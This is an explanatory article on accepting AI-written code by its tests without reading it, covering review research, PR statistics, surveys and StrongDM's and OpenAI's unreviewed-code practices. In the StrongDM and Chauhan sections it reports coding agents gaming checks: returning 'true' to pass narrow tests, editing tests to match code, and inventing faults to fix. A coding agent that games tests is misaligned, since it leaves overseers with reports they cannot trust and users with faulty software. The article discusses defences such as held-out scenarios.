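# Judging AI-written code by its tests without reading it: the evidence on quality, maintainability and risk

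## What test-only review is, and what reading code was for

In test-only review, a person decides whether to accept AI-written code by looking at its test results, especially the failures, without reading the code. The person states what the program should do, and the AI system writes the code and runs the tests. By early 2026, some professional teams were building software this way. For decades, many software teams had used code review, in which someone other than the author reads each change before it goes into use. Whether teams can safely stop reading code depends on what that reading did for them and how much of it tests can do instead.

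### One change, two workflows

Suppose an online shop wants a new rule that takes 10% off the goods in orders with $100 or more of goods, but leaves shipping at full price. If shipping costs $8, an order with $120 of goods should come to $116, and one with $80 of goods should come to $88.

In the older workflow, a programmer finds the code that adds up an order, edits it on a separate copy, and opens a pull request, which is a proposed change to the shop's shared codebase that others can check before anyone accepts it. Many teams keep their code on GitHub, and its documentation page *About pull requests* lists what a colleague finds there. One tab holds the diff, the list of lines that the change adds and removes. Another holds the results of the test suite, a set of automated checks that run the program and compare what it does with what people expect, for instance that the $120 order comes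 to $116. The colleague reads the diff and comments on lines that look wrong or unclear, and the programmer answers or revises. Then one of them merges the change, accepting it into the shared codebase.

The newer workflow starts from a specification, a written statement of what the software must do, such as the discount rule above. The developer gives the specification to a coding agent, an AI system that edits files, runs commands and tests, and repeats until the task is done. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison defines agents in general as systems that "run tools in a loop to achieve a goal". In *What is agentic engineering?*, he explains that the most important tool for coding is the one that executes code, because it lets the agent check whether its code works. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the guide to one such agent, divides the loop into gathering context, taking action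 and verifying results.

In the shop example, the agent might search the codebase for the function that adds up an order and write the new rule into it. It then adds three tests, for orders with $120, $80 and exactly $100 of goods. The third test fails because the agent wrote "more than 100" where the specification has "100 or more", so the order comes to $108 instead of $98. The agent reads the error message, corrects the comparison and runs the whole suite again. Every test passes, and the change goes into the codebase.

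The developer has seen a specification and passing test results. If the agent had failed to fix the fault, or if the discount had broken an older test, the developer would have seen the failure and stepped in. Nobody has looked at the diff, so the discount rule is now unread code, meaning code that a team merged without a human reading the changed lines.

Developers can use a coding agent with or without reading the code it writes. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* describes an everyday case in which a user asks for a "like" button and the agent reads the code, makes the edit, runs the tests and returns the result, with the user directing each turn. The agent and the loop are the same whether or not the user then reads the diff.

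### Where the practice sits on Shapiro's scale

In January 2026 the entrepreneur Dan Shapiro proposed a scale for AI-assisted programming, based on the levels of driving automation. Willison (2026) summarised it in *The Five Levels*. Despite the title, the scale has six levels, numbered from zero.

| Level | Shapiro's name | What the human does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Spicy autocomplete | Takes suggestions, or pastes snippets from a chatbot |
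| 1 | Coding intern | Hands over minor snippets and reviews all of them |
| 2 | Junior developer | Programs alongside the model and reviews every line |
| 3 | Developer | Reviews code full time, while AI writes most of it |
| 4 | Engineering team | Works on specifications and plans, while agents do the work |
| 5 | Dark software factory | Supplies specifications and gets software back |

Test-only review begins between levels 3 and 4. In *The Five Levels Are Gated by Verification, Not Intelligence*, Phoenix sums up level 3 as "Your life is diffs". In Phoenix's summary of level 4, the developer writes specifications, leaves for 12 hours and comes back to check whether the tests pass, which is the discount workflow on a larger scale.

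Level 5 takes its name from factories that run with the lights off because only robots work there. Practitioners use "software factory" for a setup in which many agents turn specifications into shipped software. In *Software Factories, Light and Dark*, Osmani (2026) uses "dark" to mean that the code ships without any human having read it, checked only by other machines. Willison had seen one such team at work, later revealed to be StrongDM's. Its members never looked at the code and put their effort into designing the tests, simulations and demonstrations meant to prove that the software worked. StrongDM's published method involves no human review, as Willison (2026) reported in *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software*. People in a dark factory therefore still have plenty to do, but they work on the system that checks the code and may never see an individual change.

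A developer's place on this scale can change from project to project. Phoenix reports working at level 4 on his own projects, where strict automatic checks cover most of what can go wrong, but dropping straight back to level 2, with the same model, in a client's old codebase that has unreliable tests and undocumented conventions. "Do you read the code?" is therefore a poor survey question, because for someone like Phoenix the answer depends on the project.

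### How it differs from vibe coding

The older and better-known term "vibe coding" also covers code that nobody reads. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy coined it in February 2025 for a way of working in which the programmer forgets that the code exists. "I 'Accept All' always, I don't read the diffs anymore," he wrote. He pasted error messages back to the model without comment, and if a bug would not go away, he worked around it or asked for random changes. He recommended the method for throwaway weekend projects. He does not mention tests in the post, which Willison (2025) reproduced in *Not all AI-assisted programming is vibe coding (but vibe coding rocks)*.

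That omission usefully separates vibe coding from test-only review. Willison's shorter definition of vibe coding, building software with a language model "without reviewing the code it writes", would cover both, but they rest on different evidence. A vibe coder building a shop would put $120 of goods in the basket, see a total of $116 and move on, probably without ever trying an order of exactly $100. Under test-only review, a test suite must pass before the merge and runs again at each later change, so next month's gift-wrapping feature cannot break the discount unnoticed, at least for orders the tests cover.

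In 2025, Willison's rule was to commit no production code that he could not explain to somebody else. By May 2026, in *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I'd like*, he admitted that he had stopped reviewing every line, even in production work. For a routine job, such as a web endpoint that runs a database query and returns the results, he would have the agent add tests and documentation and trust it to get the code right. He found this "quite upsetting". He has 25 years of software engineering experience, so test-only review is not confined to people who could not have read the code anyway. In his later usage, "vibe coding" means unreviewed code of prototype quality, in contrast to code that its author has brought up to production standard. Unread code with a serious test suite falls somewhere between the two.

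### What reviewers did before agents

Michael Fagan formalized code reading in 1976 as line-by-line inspection by a group in long meetings. Most teams later moved to a lighter form, in which a colleague reads the diff in a review tool and comments beside the lines. In *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, Bacchelli and Bird (2013) studied what this lighter form achieves at Microsoft. They watched and interviewed 17 developers and testers as they reviewed code, surveyed 165 managers and 873 programmers, and sorted 570 comments from 200 review discussions into categories.

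Finding defects was the main reason people gave for reviewing, ranked first by 44% of the programmers and 44% of the managers. But only 78 of the 570 comments, or 14%, were about defects, which put defects fourth among nine categories. Of those, 65 concerned fairly simple logic errors, such as a wrong condition or a forgotten corner case, and five concerned security. The largest category, with 29%, was what the researchers called code improvements, which covered following better practices, deleting unused code and making code easier to read. The second largest was understanding, in which reviewers asked what a change was for and authors explained.

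People now cite the 14% often in arguments about agents. Osmani (2026), in *The Code Nobody Reads*, uses it to argue that review was never mostly about bugs, and describes the remaining comments as teaching, sharing context, suggesting better approaches and keeping team norms. The paper supports the first half of that better than the second. The biggest group of comments was ordinary tidying, and only 12 comments were specifically about passing on knowledge, although all but one of the interviewees named learning as a reason to review. (Bacchelli and Bird had not expected to find evidence of such social benefits in the comments, because they are harder to quantify, so the 12 is probably an undercount.)

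The 14% is a share of all comments, including questions and answers. If only the 78 comments about defects and the 165 about code improvements are counted, defects make up about a third. The sample also included only discussions with at least two comments, so it left out cases where a reviewer pointed out a bug and the author fixed it without replying. And the count gives a remark about a variable name the same weight as the discovery of a security hole.

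Understanding the code was also the reviewers' main difficulty. In the survey, 91% said that unfamiliar files take longer to review, and 82% said that reviewers who know the files give different feedback, which they described as deeper and more likely to catch subtle faults. Programmers rated finding defects as the task that requires the most understanding of a change. Bacchelli and Bird concluded that relying on review for quality assurance may be risky, since review rarely finds deep or subtle problems. Their warning was about people reviewing code written by people, years before coding agents, and it weakens any argument that assumes careful reading is the norm.

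In an earlier study, *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?*, Mäntylä and Lassenius (2009) asked more directly what kinds of problems reviewers find. They examined nine reviews at a company that makes engineering design software, with 388 findings, and 23 reviews by university students, with 371. They counted as a defect anything the review team agreed was a departure from quality. They separated functional defects, which may make the system fail when the code runs, from evolvability defects, which don't change the program's behavior but make the code harder to understand, modify or extend, more prone to error, or out of line with standards.

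About 75% of the findings were evolvability defects. After the researchers removed false alarms, the share was 77% in the company and 85% among the students. In the company, more than half of these defects concerned structure, such as a function in the wrong place, duplicated logic or a needlessly complicated solution. About a third concerned names, comments and other documentation. Only about a tenth concerned layout, which formatting tools can mostly fix.

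This study is useful for judging test-only review because the code had already been tested. The company's programmers tried out their features before each review, and the students had run automated unit tests. The reviewers therefore found defects that testing had missed, and these were mostly evolvability defects, which no test could have caught because they don't change what the program does. But the 75% figure depends partly on testing having come before review. Reviewers would find more functional defects in code that had been tested less, and might find fewer in code from an agent that had run hundreds of tests. The study also covers a single company, and one researcher did nearly all the classifying, though a second rater agreed on 82% of a sample of 95.

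*Modern Code Reviews in Open-source Projects* (Beller and colleagues, 2014) classified more than 1,400 changes made during review in two open-source projects and found the same 75 to 25 ratio of maintainability changes to functional ones. Counting changes instead of comments avoids some of the trouble with the Microsoft count, because between 10% and 22% of the changes were not prompted by an explicit comment.

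How much the 75% matters depends on how long the software will be maintained. Mäntylä and Lassenius cite two experiments that compared systems with the same functions but different structure. Changes and repairs took 28% to 36% longer in the worse-structured system. They say that looking for such defects makes very little sense if nobody will ever modify the program.

### What a test reports and what a reader can judge

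A test shows how a program behaves on inputs that someone chose. The discount rule passes on all three of its test inputs, but it could still have the following problems.

The agent may have rewritten the discount calculation in the code that produces invoices instead of calling the existing function. Both copies give the right answer today, so no test fails. When the shop raises the threshold to $150, somebody has to find and change both copies. This is a structural fault, like most of those in the 2009 study.

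Whether the discount should apply to gift cards depends on what the shop intended. If the program treats them as goods, a $100 gift card now sells for $90, which the shop probably didn't want. Tests that the agent derives from the same reading of "goods" will still pass.

The specification leaves out refunds. A customer who buys $120 of goods pays $45 for a $50 item after the discount. If the customer returns that item and the refund code still pays back the list price, the shop loses $5 on each such return. The fault is in a file the agent never touched, so it is not in the diff either, and only a reader who knows how the shop handles refunds is likely to think of it.

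A reader can raise all three points, but the Microsoft results suggest that many would not, particularly in code they do not know well. Readers also miss things that tests catch easily. The difference between "more than 100" and "100 or more" can be a single character in a diff, which is easy to overlook, but a test at exactly $100 catches the mistake every time. Osmani suspects that code that fails in production often looks fine in the diff. Once someone has thought of gift cards or refunds, a test for either takes a few minutes to write.

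## How much agent-written code goes unread

GitHub's public record shows comments, approvals and merges, but not who has read a diff. A developer who reads every line and merges without commenting looks the same in that record as one who never opened the file. Estimates of how much agent-written code goes unread therefore rely on indirect evidence from review activity on public pull requests (PRs) and developers' accounts of their own habits.

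### Review activity on public pull requests

For *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University (2026) collected the PR histories of 2,860 public GitHub projects, more than 2.5 million PRs in all. Each project had at least ten stars (GitHub's form of bookmark) and had received PRs from both agents and humans between May and November 2025. The researchers identified agents by traces such as account names and the labels that agents give their working copies. The results puzzled them, so they built a theory of review from what practitioners write about it.

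In mid-2025, more than half of the agent PRs that these projects merged had no human review. By February 2026 the share had fallen to about 12%, slightly below the figure for human-written PRs, which stayed near 14% throughout. The median time to merge an agent PR rose from about 20 minutes in May 2025 to two to three hours by early 2026.

The 12% figure is calculated from all merged PRs pooled together, so projects with many PRs dominate it. Suppose one project merges 90 agent PRs and reviews them all, while another merges 10 and reviews none. The pooled no-review share is 10%, but the average of the two projects' shares is 50%. When Agarwal and colleagues averaged across projects this way, the share with no human review was 34.5% for agent PRs and 30.5% for human PRs. Those averages also cover the whole period, including the early months when most agent PRs went without review.

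Merging without review is concentrated in a minority of projects. The median project merged almost no PRs without review in any month, whether agents or humans wrote them. But 34% of the projects with agent PRs in May 2025 reviewed none of those PRs, as did 13% of the projects with agent PRs in February 2026.

The no-review rate for agent PRs also varied with the kind of change. Among projects that merged some PRs without review, it was 25% for bug fixes, 41% for refactoring (restructuring code without changing what it does) and 69% for tests. For human PRs, it stayed between 8% and 14% for every kind of change. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that projects choose what to review by how risky it looks. That is a reasonable way to save time if someone reads the main code, but a developer who judges code only by its tests relies on those tests, and in these projects they were the part people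 checked least.

### Whether the developer who started the agent counts as a reviewer

Agarwal and colleagues also sorted merged PRs by which humans took part in the review thread. The table gives the average across projects.

| Humans in the review thread | Agent PRs | Human PRs |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the author, or the developer who started the agent | 40.1% | 21.5% |
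| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

The second row is ambiguous for agent PRs. In the discount example, suppose the developer who wrote the specification looks over the agent's PR, leaves a comment and merges it. If the agent counts as the author, the developer is an independent reviewer, and the last three rows all count as independent review, for a total of 65.5%. If the agent counts as a tool, the developer is the author checking their own work, so only the last two rows count and the total drops to 25.4%. For human PRs, the last two rows total 48.0%. Agent PRs are therefore independently reviewed either more often than human PRs or about half as often, depending on whether the agent counts as the author.

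Code that the developer has read isn't unread under either definition, so the first row is the relevant one. The definition does matter for judging what a second person adds. A developer who left refunds out of the specification is likely to overlook them again in the diff, while a colleague might ask what happens to them. And if only the developer looks at the code, the colleague doesn't learn how the discount works.

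Taking part in a PR's thread is also weak evidence that someone read the code. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, classified the comments that humans left on agent PRs and found that 28% were instructions to an AI tool, such as a request to fix a failing check. A developer who relied only on tests would leave the same kind of comment, telling the agent to fix a failure and merging once the tests passed. Some of the 40.1% in the table may be code merged this way without being read, but the data don't show how much.

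### Where the 61% figure comes from

Duma and colleagues also report that of 33,596 agent PRs in public projects with at least 100 stars, 20,621 (61.4%) had no recorded review by a person or a machine. Another 7,625 had reviews only from AI tools, so 28,246 PRs (84%) had no visible human involvement.

Neither percentage measures how much code goes unread. Duma and colleagues counted PRs whether or not they were merged, and a rejected PR never becomes part of the project's code. They also classed a PR without comments as unreviewed, even if someone had silently approved it, because they could not distinguish silent approval from neglect. Their data come from AIDev, a public collection of agent PRs whose reviews date from roughly the first seven months of 2025. For the end of that period, Agarwal and colleagues also found no human review on more than half of merged agent PRs.

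In projects that had both agent and human PRs, 69.9% of agent PRs showed no human involvement in review, compared with 69.2% of human PRs. It seems more likely that developers in these projects often read code without leaving a comment than that they seldom read each other's code. Either way, the 84% figure doesn't show that people neglect agent code in particular, because the gap between agent and human PRs nearly disappears when both come from the same projects.

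Approval does not prove that a reviewer read the code, either. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) used AIDev to follow 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent PRs. The overall share of reviews that ended in approval rose from 30.1% in the earlier part of each person's record to 36.8% in the later part. Comments per review fell from 1.01 in the earliest tenth of their reviews to 0.79 in the latest. Meanwhile, approval of human PRs in the same projects fell, so reviewers had not simply become more lenient with everyone.

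Yu and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that reviewers look less closely out of habit after a run of good experiences. But they didn't measure code quality, and updates to the agents during 2025 may have improved the code enough to justify more approvals and fewer comments.

Agarwal and colleagues note that this trend conflicts with their own finding that oversight is growing. The two findings conflict less than they appear to, because one study measured how many PRs get a review and the other measured how much effort reviewers put into each. Busy teams could be reviewing more PRs while spending less time on each one.

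### What developers say they do

Public PRs leave out most company code and any changes that developers commit without opening a PR, as people working alone often do. Agent-written code can also be mistaken for human work when a developer runs the agent on their own machine and submits the result under their own name. A team like StrongDM's could ship unread code for years without appearing in any of these counts. Surveys can reach such developers, but they depend on honest answers and on how people understand the word "review".

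In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026. About half (52%) said they carefully review most or all of the code their agents write. To check it, 56% said they inspect diffs, and 38% said they rely on automated tests or continuous integration (CI), which runs a project's checks whenever someone submits a change. Respondents could choose several methods, so the 38% includes people who also inspect diffs and is not an estimate of how many rely on tests alone.

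In the same survey, 69% of developers agreed that line-by-line review cannot keep up with agent-generated code, and half said they sometimes approve code they do not fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. More of them reported giving agents high autonomy in testing (53%) than in any other task, which fits the low rate of review for test changes on GitHub. Wu and colleagues recruited through social media, referrals and a paid survey platform, and they do not present the sample as representative. They discarded 380 of 583 submissions, mostly because respondents had finished suspiciously fast.

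Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe by LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers. While 82% said developers manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it, 58% said they understand the intent of the code but not every detail, and 11% said they mostly check that it runs and passes its tests. The 11% figure is the closest to a direct measurement of test-only review, and it suggests that some of what teams call manual review doesn't involve reading the code.

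The survey's sponsor, CodeRabbit, sells AI code review, so it has an interest in showing that human reviewers are overloaded. Its chief executive, Harjot Gill, told Kerner that most of the company's own low-risk changes ship without human review.

Vendors' surveys measure different kinds of checking, so their results can seem to conflict. According to New Relic's *The 2026 State of AI Coding Report* (2026), 62% of technology leaders say their teams ship AI-generated code without line-by-line manual verification. That is compatible with LeadDev's 82%, because a developer who skims a diff before merging has reviewed the code manually but has not verified every line. Sonar, which sells tools that check code, surveyed more than 1,100 developers in October 2025, and 48% said they always check AI-assisted code before committing it, though a developer who only runs the tests could say the same.

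The surveys suggest that partial reading is common and that only a minority rely entirely on tests, perhaps one respondent in ten in LeadDev's sample. The true share could be higher, since people may be reluctant to admit skipping a step their employer expects. Users of agents may also answer differently from managers describing a whole team.

Formal rules are little better as evidence of what people do. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites a count by Hora and Robbes of AI policies in GitHub's 1,000 most-starred repositories. Only 118 had one, and 74% of those, fewer than 90 repositories, required human involvement. A policy can require that without requiring anyone to read the diff. In the paper's own survey of 239 people with review experience, reviewers wanted more than a passing CI run before giving an AI-written PR their time, including an explanation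 of the change and someone who would take responsibility for it after the merge.

### Projects without tests

A developer who skips the diff can rely on test results only if the project has tests. *Do Vibe-Coded Projects Contain Tests?* (Hora, Montandon and Petrillo, 2026) examined 335 public projects whose creators describe them as vibe-coded and found test files in 177 of them (52.8%). It found none in the other 158, so reviewing those projects by tests alone was probably impossible.

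About 90% of popular GitHub projects have tests, but most of the vibe-coded projects were small, with a median of nine stars. Hora and colleagues therefore also drew a random control group from projects of similar age, language, popularity and number of commits (saved sets of changes). Small projects often lack tests, whether or not they are labelled vibe-coded. In the control group, 57.0% had tests, and the difference from the vibe-coded group was not statistically significant.

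Where tests existed, they were usually added early. The first commit included tests in 86 projects, which is 48.6% of the 177 projects with tests and about a quarter of all 335. At least half of the tested projects had their first test on the first day. In the median tested project, a quarter of all commits changed test files, so developers or their agents kept working on the tests as the code grew.

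A project can have tests without running them automatically. Only 146 of the 335 projects had CI set up, and 101 of those mentioned tests in the configuration, so at most about 30% of the sample had CI that visibly involved tests. In the rest, a developer or an agent could still run tests by hand, but might forget.

The share of projects with tests rose from 18.2% of those created in February and March 2025 to 72.2% of those created in October and November 2026. The newer projects had less time to acquire tests, so age cannot explain the increase. Hora and colleagues suggest that agents may now write tests routinely, without being asked. They did not assess the quality of the tests. Because they identified tests by file name and folder, they may also have missed tests written inside ordinary source files, which are common in Rust. The median tested project had 13 test files, close to the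 control group's 15, while the medians for popular projects were all above 230.

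## The case for not reading the code

The surveys suggest that most developers who skip reading code skip only some of it, but a team at StrongDM made it a rule to skip all of it. StrongDM sells software that controls who can get into a company's servers, databases and other internal systems. Its co-founder and chief technology officer, Justin McCarthy, started the three-person AI team in July 2025 with Jay Taylor and Navan Chauhan. McCarthy (2026) sets out two rules for the team in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*: people do not write the code, and they do not review it.

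McCarthy traces the idea to October 2024, when Anthropic released a second version of its Claude 3.5 model. With earlier models, he writes, each round of changes added misunderstandings, duplicated logic and incompatible libraries until the product collapsed. With the new one, long runs of agent work began to "compound correctness rather than error". If each round repairs ten faults but introduces twelve, the program gets worse until somebody steps in. If each round introduces only eight, a loop of agents and checks can eventually produce a working program without anyone reading the code. The checks still have to find the faults, which was the first problem the team ran into.

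### From tests to scenarios

The team's agents did not get very far without tests. They got further once they had them, but then began taking shortcuts. McCarthy's example is code that only returns "true", which passes a narrowly written test.

In the online shop, one function might decide whether an order qualifies for the discount. If the only tests use orders of $120 and $100, which both qualify, a function that always returns "true" passes, even though it wrongly gives the discount to the $80 order. A third test would catch that, but an agent that can edit the test files could change the test to match the code. McCarthy mentions both kinds of cheating and concludes that more tests of the same kind, in the same place, would not be enough.

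The team turned to what it calls scenarios, which are end-to-end accounts of what a user does and should get. For example, a customer buys $120 of goods, returns a $50 item a week later and receives the $45 she paid for it. The team often keeps its scenarios outside the codebase as held-out tests, which the agent writing the code cannot see. McCarthy borrows the idea from machine learning, where researchers set some data aside during training to check whether a model has learned anything general. (The experiments on agents' own tests address how far hiding the tests prevents cheating.) According to StrongDM's *The Principles*, the agents keep working until the held-out scenarios pass and go on passing.

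### How a satisfaction score works

Much of StrongDM's software contains language models, so the same request can produce different behavior on different runs, and a plain pass or fail is a poor measure of it. The team instead measures "satisfaction", which McCarthy defines as the fraction of all observed runs, across all scenarios, that likely satisfy the user. A language model judges whether they do.

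Suppose the shop adds a chat assistant that uses a language model to handle customers' requests. The team writes three scenarios and runs them 100 times in all.

| Scenario | Runs | Satisfactory runs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer asks where a parcel is | 40 | 40 | 100% |
| Customer changes the delivery address | 40 | 38 | 95% |
| Customer returns a discounted item | 20 | 12 | 60% |
| All scenarios | 100 | 90 | 90% |

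Satisfaction is 90%, even though refunds go wrong two times in five. It also depends on how often the team runs each scenario, and the simple average of the three shares is only 85%. If nobody had thought of refunds, the score would have been 78 out of 80, or 97.5%, so a team can score higher by overlooking scenarios that its software handles badly.

The judge's instructions also have to cover what the shop wants, not only what the customer wants. If the assistant refunded the list price of $50 instead of $45 in the eight bad refund runs, a judge asked only whether the customer would be satisfied might pass all eight, because each customer gained $5. Satisfaction would then rise to 98%.

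McCarthy gives no score at which software is ready to ship. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* points out that no industry standard does either. It also finds a circularity in the method, because the same class of technology writes the code and decides whether it works. If the coding agents and the judge share a blind spot, more tests may not expose it. This objection applies most to the judge. The scenarios are at least partly human work, since StrongDM says people define what the system should do and which scenarios it must handle. A person who remembers to include refunds can add a case the agents missed, whoever does the scoring.

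### Testing against copies of other companies' services

StrongDM's team was building software to manage users' permissions across many connected services, such as the login service Okta and the chat service Slack. Testing against the real services is slow and sometimes dangerous. The services limit how many requests a customer can make and may mistake heavy testing for abuse, and it is risky to test failures on a live login system.

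So the team had agents build imitations of six services: Okta, Slack, Jira, Google Docs, Google Drive and Google Sheets. It calls these imitations the Digital Twin Universe. As Willison understood it from a demonstration in October 2025, the team gave its agents a service's complete public documentation and had them write a self-contained program that responds to requests as the service would. They could then add a simplified version of the service's screens. In the Slack copy, he saw a stream of simulated employees introducing themselves, each of whom would soon need access to another simulated system. McCarthy says the team can run thousands of scenarios an hour this way.

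A copy is useful only if it behaves like the original. Taylor, who built the copies, aimed for full compatibility with the most popular public client libraries, the ready-made code that other programs use to access each service. This is a clever choice because neither the team nor the agents that wrote the copy produced those libraries. According to StrongDM's *Digital Twin Universe*, the team also compares each copy with the live service until it stops finding differences. This comparison misses differences nobody looked for and any that appear later when the real service changes. Chauhan's *How to Build Your Own Software Factory* (2026) lists this later drift among the ways a software factory can fail.

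This method uses a lot of AI. McCarthy suggests that a team spending less than $1,000 a day per engineer on tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for, has "room for improvement", but he does not report what his own team spent. At that rate, three engineers working 20 days a month would spend $60,000 a month. Willison wrote that the method interested him far less at such prices, and that the question became whether a company's products were profitable enough to cover the cost. If an experienced programmer costs $100 an hour, $1,000 would also pay for ten hours of reading code, so the method might save a lot of time without saving any money.

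### Speed and attention

The argument from speed is that agents produce more code than people can read. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a product that OpenAI engineers built without writing any code by hand. It reports that the team began with an empty codebase in late August 2025 and had about a million lines five months later. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, wrote all of it, including the tests and documentation. Three engineers, later seven, merged roughly 1,500 pull requests, an average of 3.5 per engineer per day.

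A million lines over 1,500 pull requests is about 670 lines each, so each engineer was responsible for about 2,300 new lines a day. An engineer who spent an hour reading them would have had about 1.5 seconds per line. The real load was probably heavier, because the million lines exclude code the agents wrote and later replaced. Human review was optional on this team, and agents took over almost all reviewing. ZenML's *Zero Human-Written Code* describes "zero human code reviews" as one of the team's founding constraints, but Lopopolo says only that humans "may review pull requests, but aren't required to".

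Thorsten Ball, who builds the coding agent Amp with Quinn Slack, has argued along similar lines. On the Latent Space podcast episode *Amp* (2025), the two described shipping 15 times a day with no code reviews. Developers therefore didn't wait for a colleague's approval, though they may still have read what their own agents wrote. By January 2026 Ball's slogan was "the assistant is dead, long live the factory". In Amp's *Episode 9* (2026), he explained that he now took it for granted that agents write code for a developer who works with them one on one, and that he was interested in how much more they could do with less supervision.

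Opponents of reading the code also argue that it demands too much attention, since speed alone does not show that reading is a bad use of time. *More code review is bad* (2026) argues that reviewing is tiring even when the code is good, because the reviewer has to unpack all at once the small decisions that a programmer makes one by one when writing. The post adds that the amount of code now waiting for review is overwhelming. Yu and colleagues found that people left fewer comments as they reviewed more agent pull requests, which fits this account, although better agents could also explain the drop.

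Proponents also argue that an hour is better spent writing scenarios than reading code. At five minutes each, an engineer could write twelve, and all twelve would run again at every later change. An hour of reading checks only one version of the code, and the next change to the same file needs another reading. However, reading also teaches engineers about the code, and at least one opponent of review considers losing that a real loss. Martin (2026), in *Human PR Review Is Next*, says that review was how people learned the codebase, kept up with what colleagues were building and found out about better approaches. He thinks teams now have to find other ways to get those benefits deliberately.

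The attention argument is strong against giving every line the same quick look, but much weaker against reading the 50 lines that decide who gets a refund or who gets into a database. To justify a rule like StrongDM's, supporters also need to show that outside checks can reveal whatever a reader would find in those 50 lines.

### Evidence from behavior

StrongDM judges a program by its results and ignores the source code. Its *Techniques* compares code to the weights of an AI model, the millions or billions of numbers that determine what the model does. People check a model by running it and judging the results, not by reading its weights.

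In practice, Chauhan doesn't accept an agent's claim that it has fixed something without a record that proves what was true before the change and what is true after it. For a bug, the steps that trigger it must fail before the change and succeed after it. For a security update, a scanner must report the weakness before the change and find nothing after it. If the agent cannot trigger the bug, it must be free to stop and report that. Otherwise, Chauhan warns, it will invent a fault and fix that instead. He also requires that the agent be unable to alter the check.

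Running the refund code and seeing the customer get $45 back is better evidence in one respect than a colleague's opinion that the diff looks right, because it shows what the code did in that case. But runs cover only the cases somebody thought to try. Ball seems well aware of this. In *Do you know how it should work?* he approvingly quotes the computer scientist John Regehr, who calls test cases weak "even when there are a lot of them" and wants programmers to look harder for executable oracles, meaning automatic ways to decide whether a result is right.

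In the shop, one such oracle would check that the checkout and the invoice show the same total for every order. The team could run it on a million random orders without working out any expected prices. It would pass despite the duplicated discount rule in the invoice code, as long as both copies agreed. If somebody raised the threshold in only one copy, it would fail at once. The team can therefore leave some structural faults that reviewers used to find by reading until they change what the program does, provided a check is in place to catch the change. The team still has to do the extra work of changing two copies.

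Martin also relies on the software's behavior as evidence, though he openly accepts more risk than StrongDM does. He writes that it isn't safe to stop reading code, but that he decided to act as if he had to, because the speed he had already accepted required it. He begins each project with the constraint "I will not read a line of this code". For a service that supplies live American football scores, he would start from what a user needs: scores that match the game, responses within 200 milliseconds, and no passwords leaked into the logs. Agents write tests for these requirements, and he doesn't read the tests line by line either. Then he uses the product himself and tries to break it. He sets the requirements and carries out this final trial himself so that the checks don't all come from the same source as the code.

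StrongDM's stated method infers correctness only from how the code behaves. Martin and Lopopolo's team at OpenAI don't rely on a person reading diffs either, but they check the code itself automatically, evidently because they think code can pass its behavioral tests and still be bad. Lopopolo's team divided its program into fixed layers and had automatic checks reject any code that reached across them in the wrong direction. Other checks limited file size and enforced naming rules. Martin built a tool that looks for duplication, needless complexity and bogus tests.

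### Replacing code instead of repairing it

If agents can rewrite a program in an afternoon, its owner has less reason to care how well any one version is written. StrongDM acted on this idea when it released Attractor, the coding agent at the center of its factory. Willison found that the public release contained no code, only three documents specifying the program in great detail and instructions to give them to a coding agent. One programmer who did this got a working agent from specifications he estimated at 6,000 to 7,000 lines. Somebody still has to write and understand specifications that long, so some of the reading has moved from the code to the specifications.

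Heavybit's *Validation, Digital Clones & The Case for Rapid Fire Bets*, a summary of a talk by McCarthy, applies the same thinking to whole features. Agents run thousands of simulations and quickly try what might work. Lopopolo makes a milder version of the argument for everyday faults. He argues that when agents produce changes far faster than people can look at them, "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive", so his team has few checks that can block a merge. He adds that this would be irresponsible for a team that produces changes slowly.

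Regeneration works best when the specification and the scenarios cover everything users depend on. The shop's specification leaves out refunds, so one version of the program might refund the list price and the next the discounted price, and both would pass all the tests. Reading the code would not necessarily have prevented that, but a team that keeps its code and changes it gradually at least keeps behavior it never wrote down. New code also doesn't undo what the old code has already done. The shop can replace a faulty refund function in minutes, but it will have trouble getting its $5 back from each customer.

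### What the teams have reported about results

StrongDM has shown that its method produces working software. When Willison visited in October 2025, three months after the team began, he saw the coding agent, copies of half a dozen services and many simulated users working through scenarios. StrongDM's *Factory* lists three products from the team: Attractor; StrongDM ID, a login system; and cxdb, which stores agents' conversations and tool output. The team published the code of cxdb, about 32,000 lines in three programming languages.

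It has not published a defect rate or an incident rate, or compared its products with similar software that people had reviewed. Its account is good evidence that three people can build a lot this way, but without those figures it gives little indication of how often the results fail. The missing figures matter more because the team builds security software, which Willison thought was the last thing anyone would expect a team to build from unreviewed AI code.

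After cxdb's release, an outside programmer spent a few minutes reading its Rust code and reported several likely bugs, without confirming any, as well as places where the program silently ignored errors and a block of about 800 lines. A member of StrongDM's team welcomed the criticism, said he would have agents work on it and conceded that human experts could still beat the models in general. Another user reported that the installation instructions referred to a ready-made package that did not exist. A method that ignores internal structure would be expected to produce long blocks of code. The installation fault is more awkward for StrongDM, because a scenario in which a new user follows the instructions should have caught it. Still, a few complaints about one newly released program cannot show whether it is worse than reviewed software of the same size.

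The team did not stay together at StrongDM for long. Ordman (2026), in *Delinea Completes StrongDM Acquisition to Secure AI Agents with Continuous Identity Authorization*, announced on 5 March 2026 that Delinea, another maker of access-control software, had bought the company. McCarthy now runs a new company, Diffusion, and continues to work on software factories. Chauhan's guide followed in May. It offers advice but no results, which he hoped to present in another post six months later. His advice is less absolute than the February rules. He prefers to let routine work go straight through while riskier work waits for a human, and he wants every pull request to include its diff as well as its test evidence. The dangers he names include a check that tests the wrong thing and an agent that learns to satisfy the checks instead of the user.

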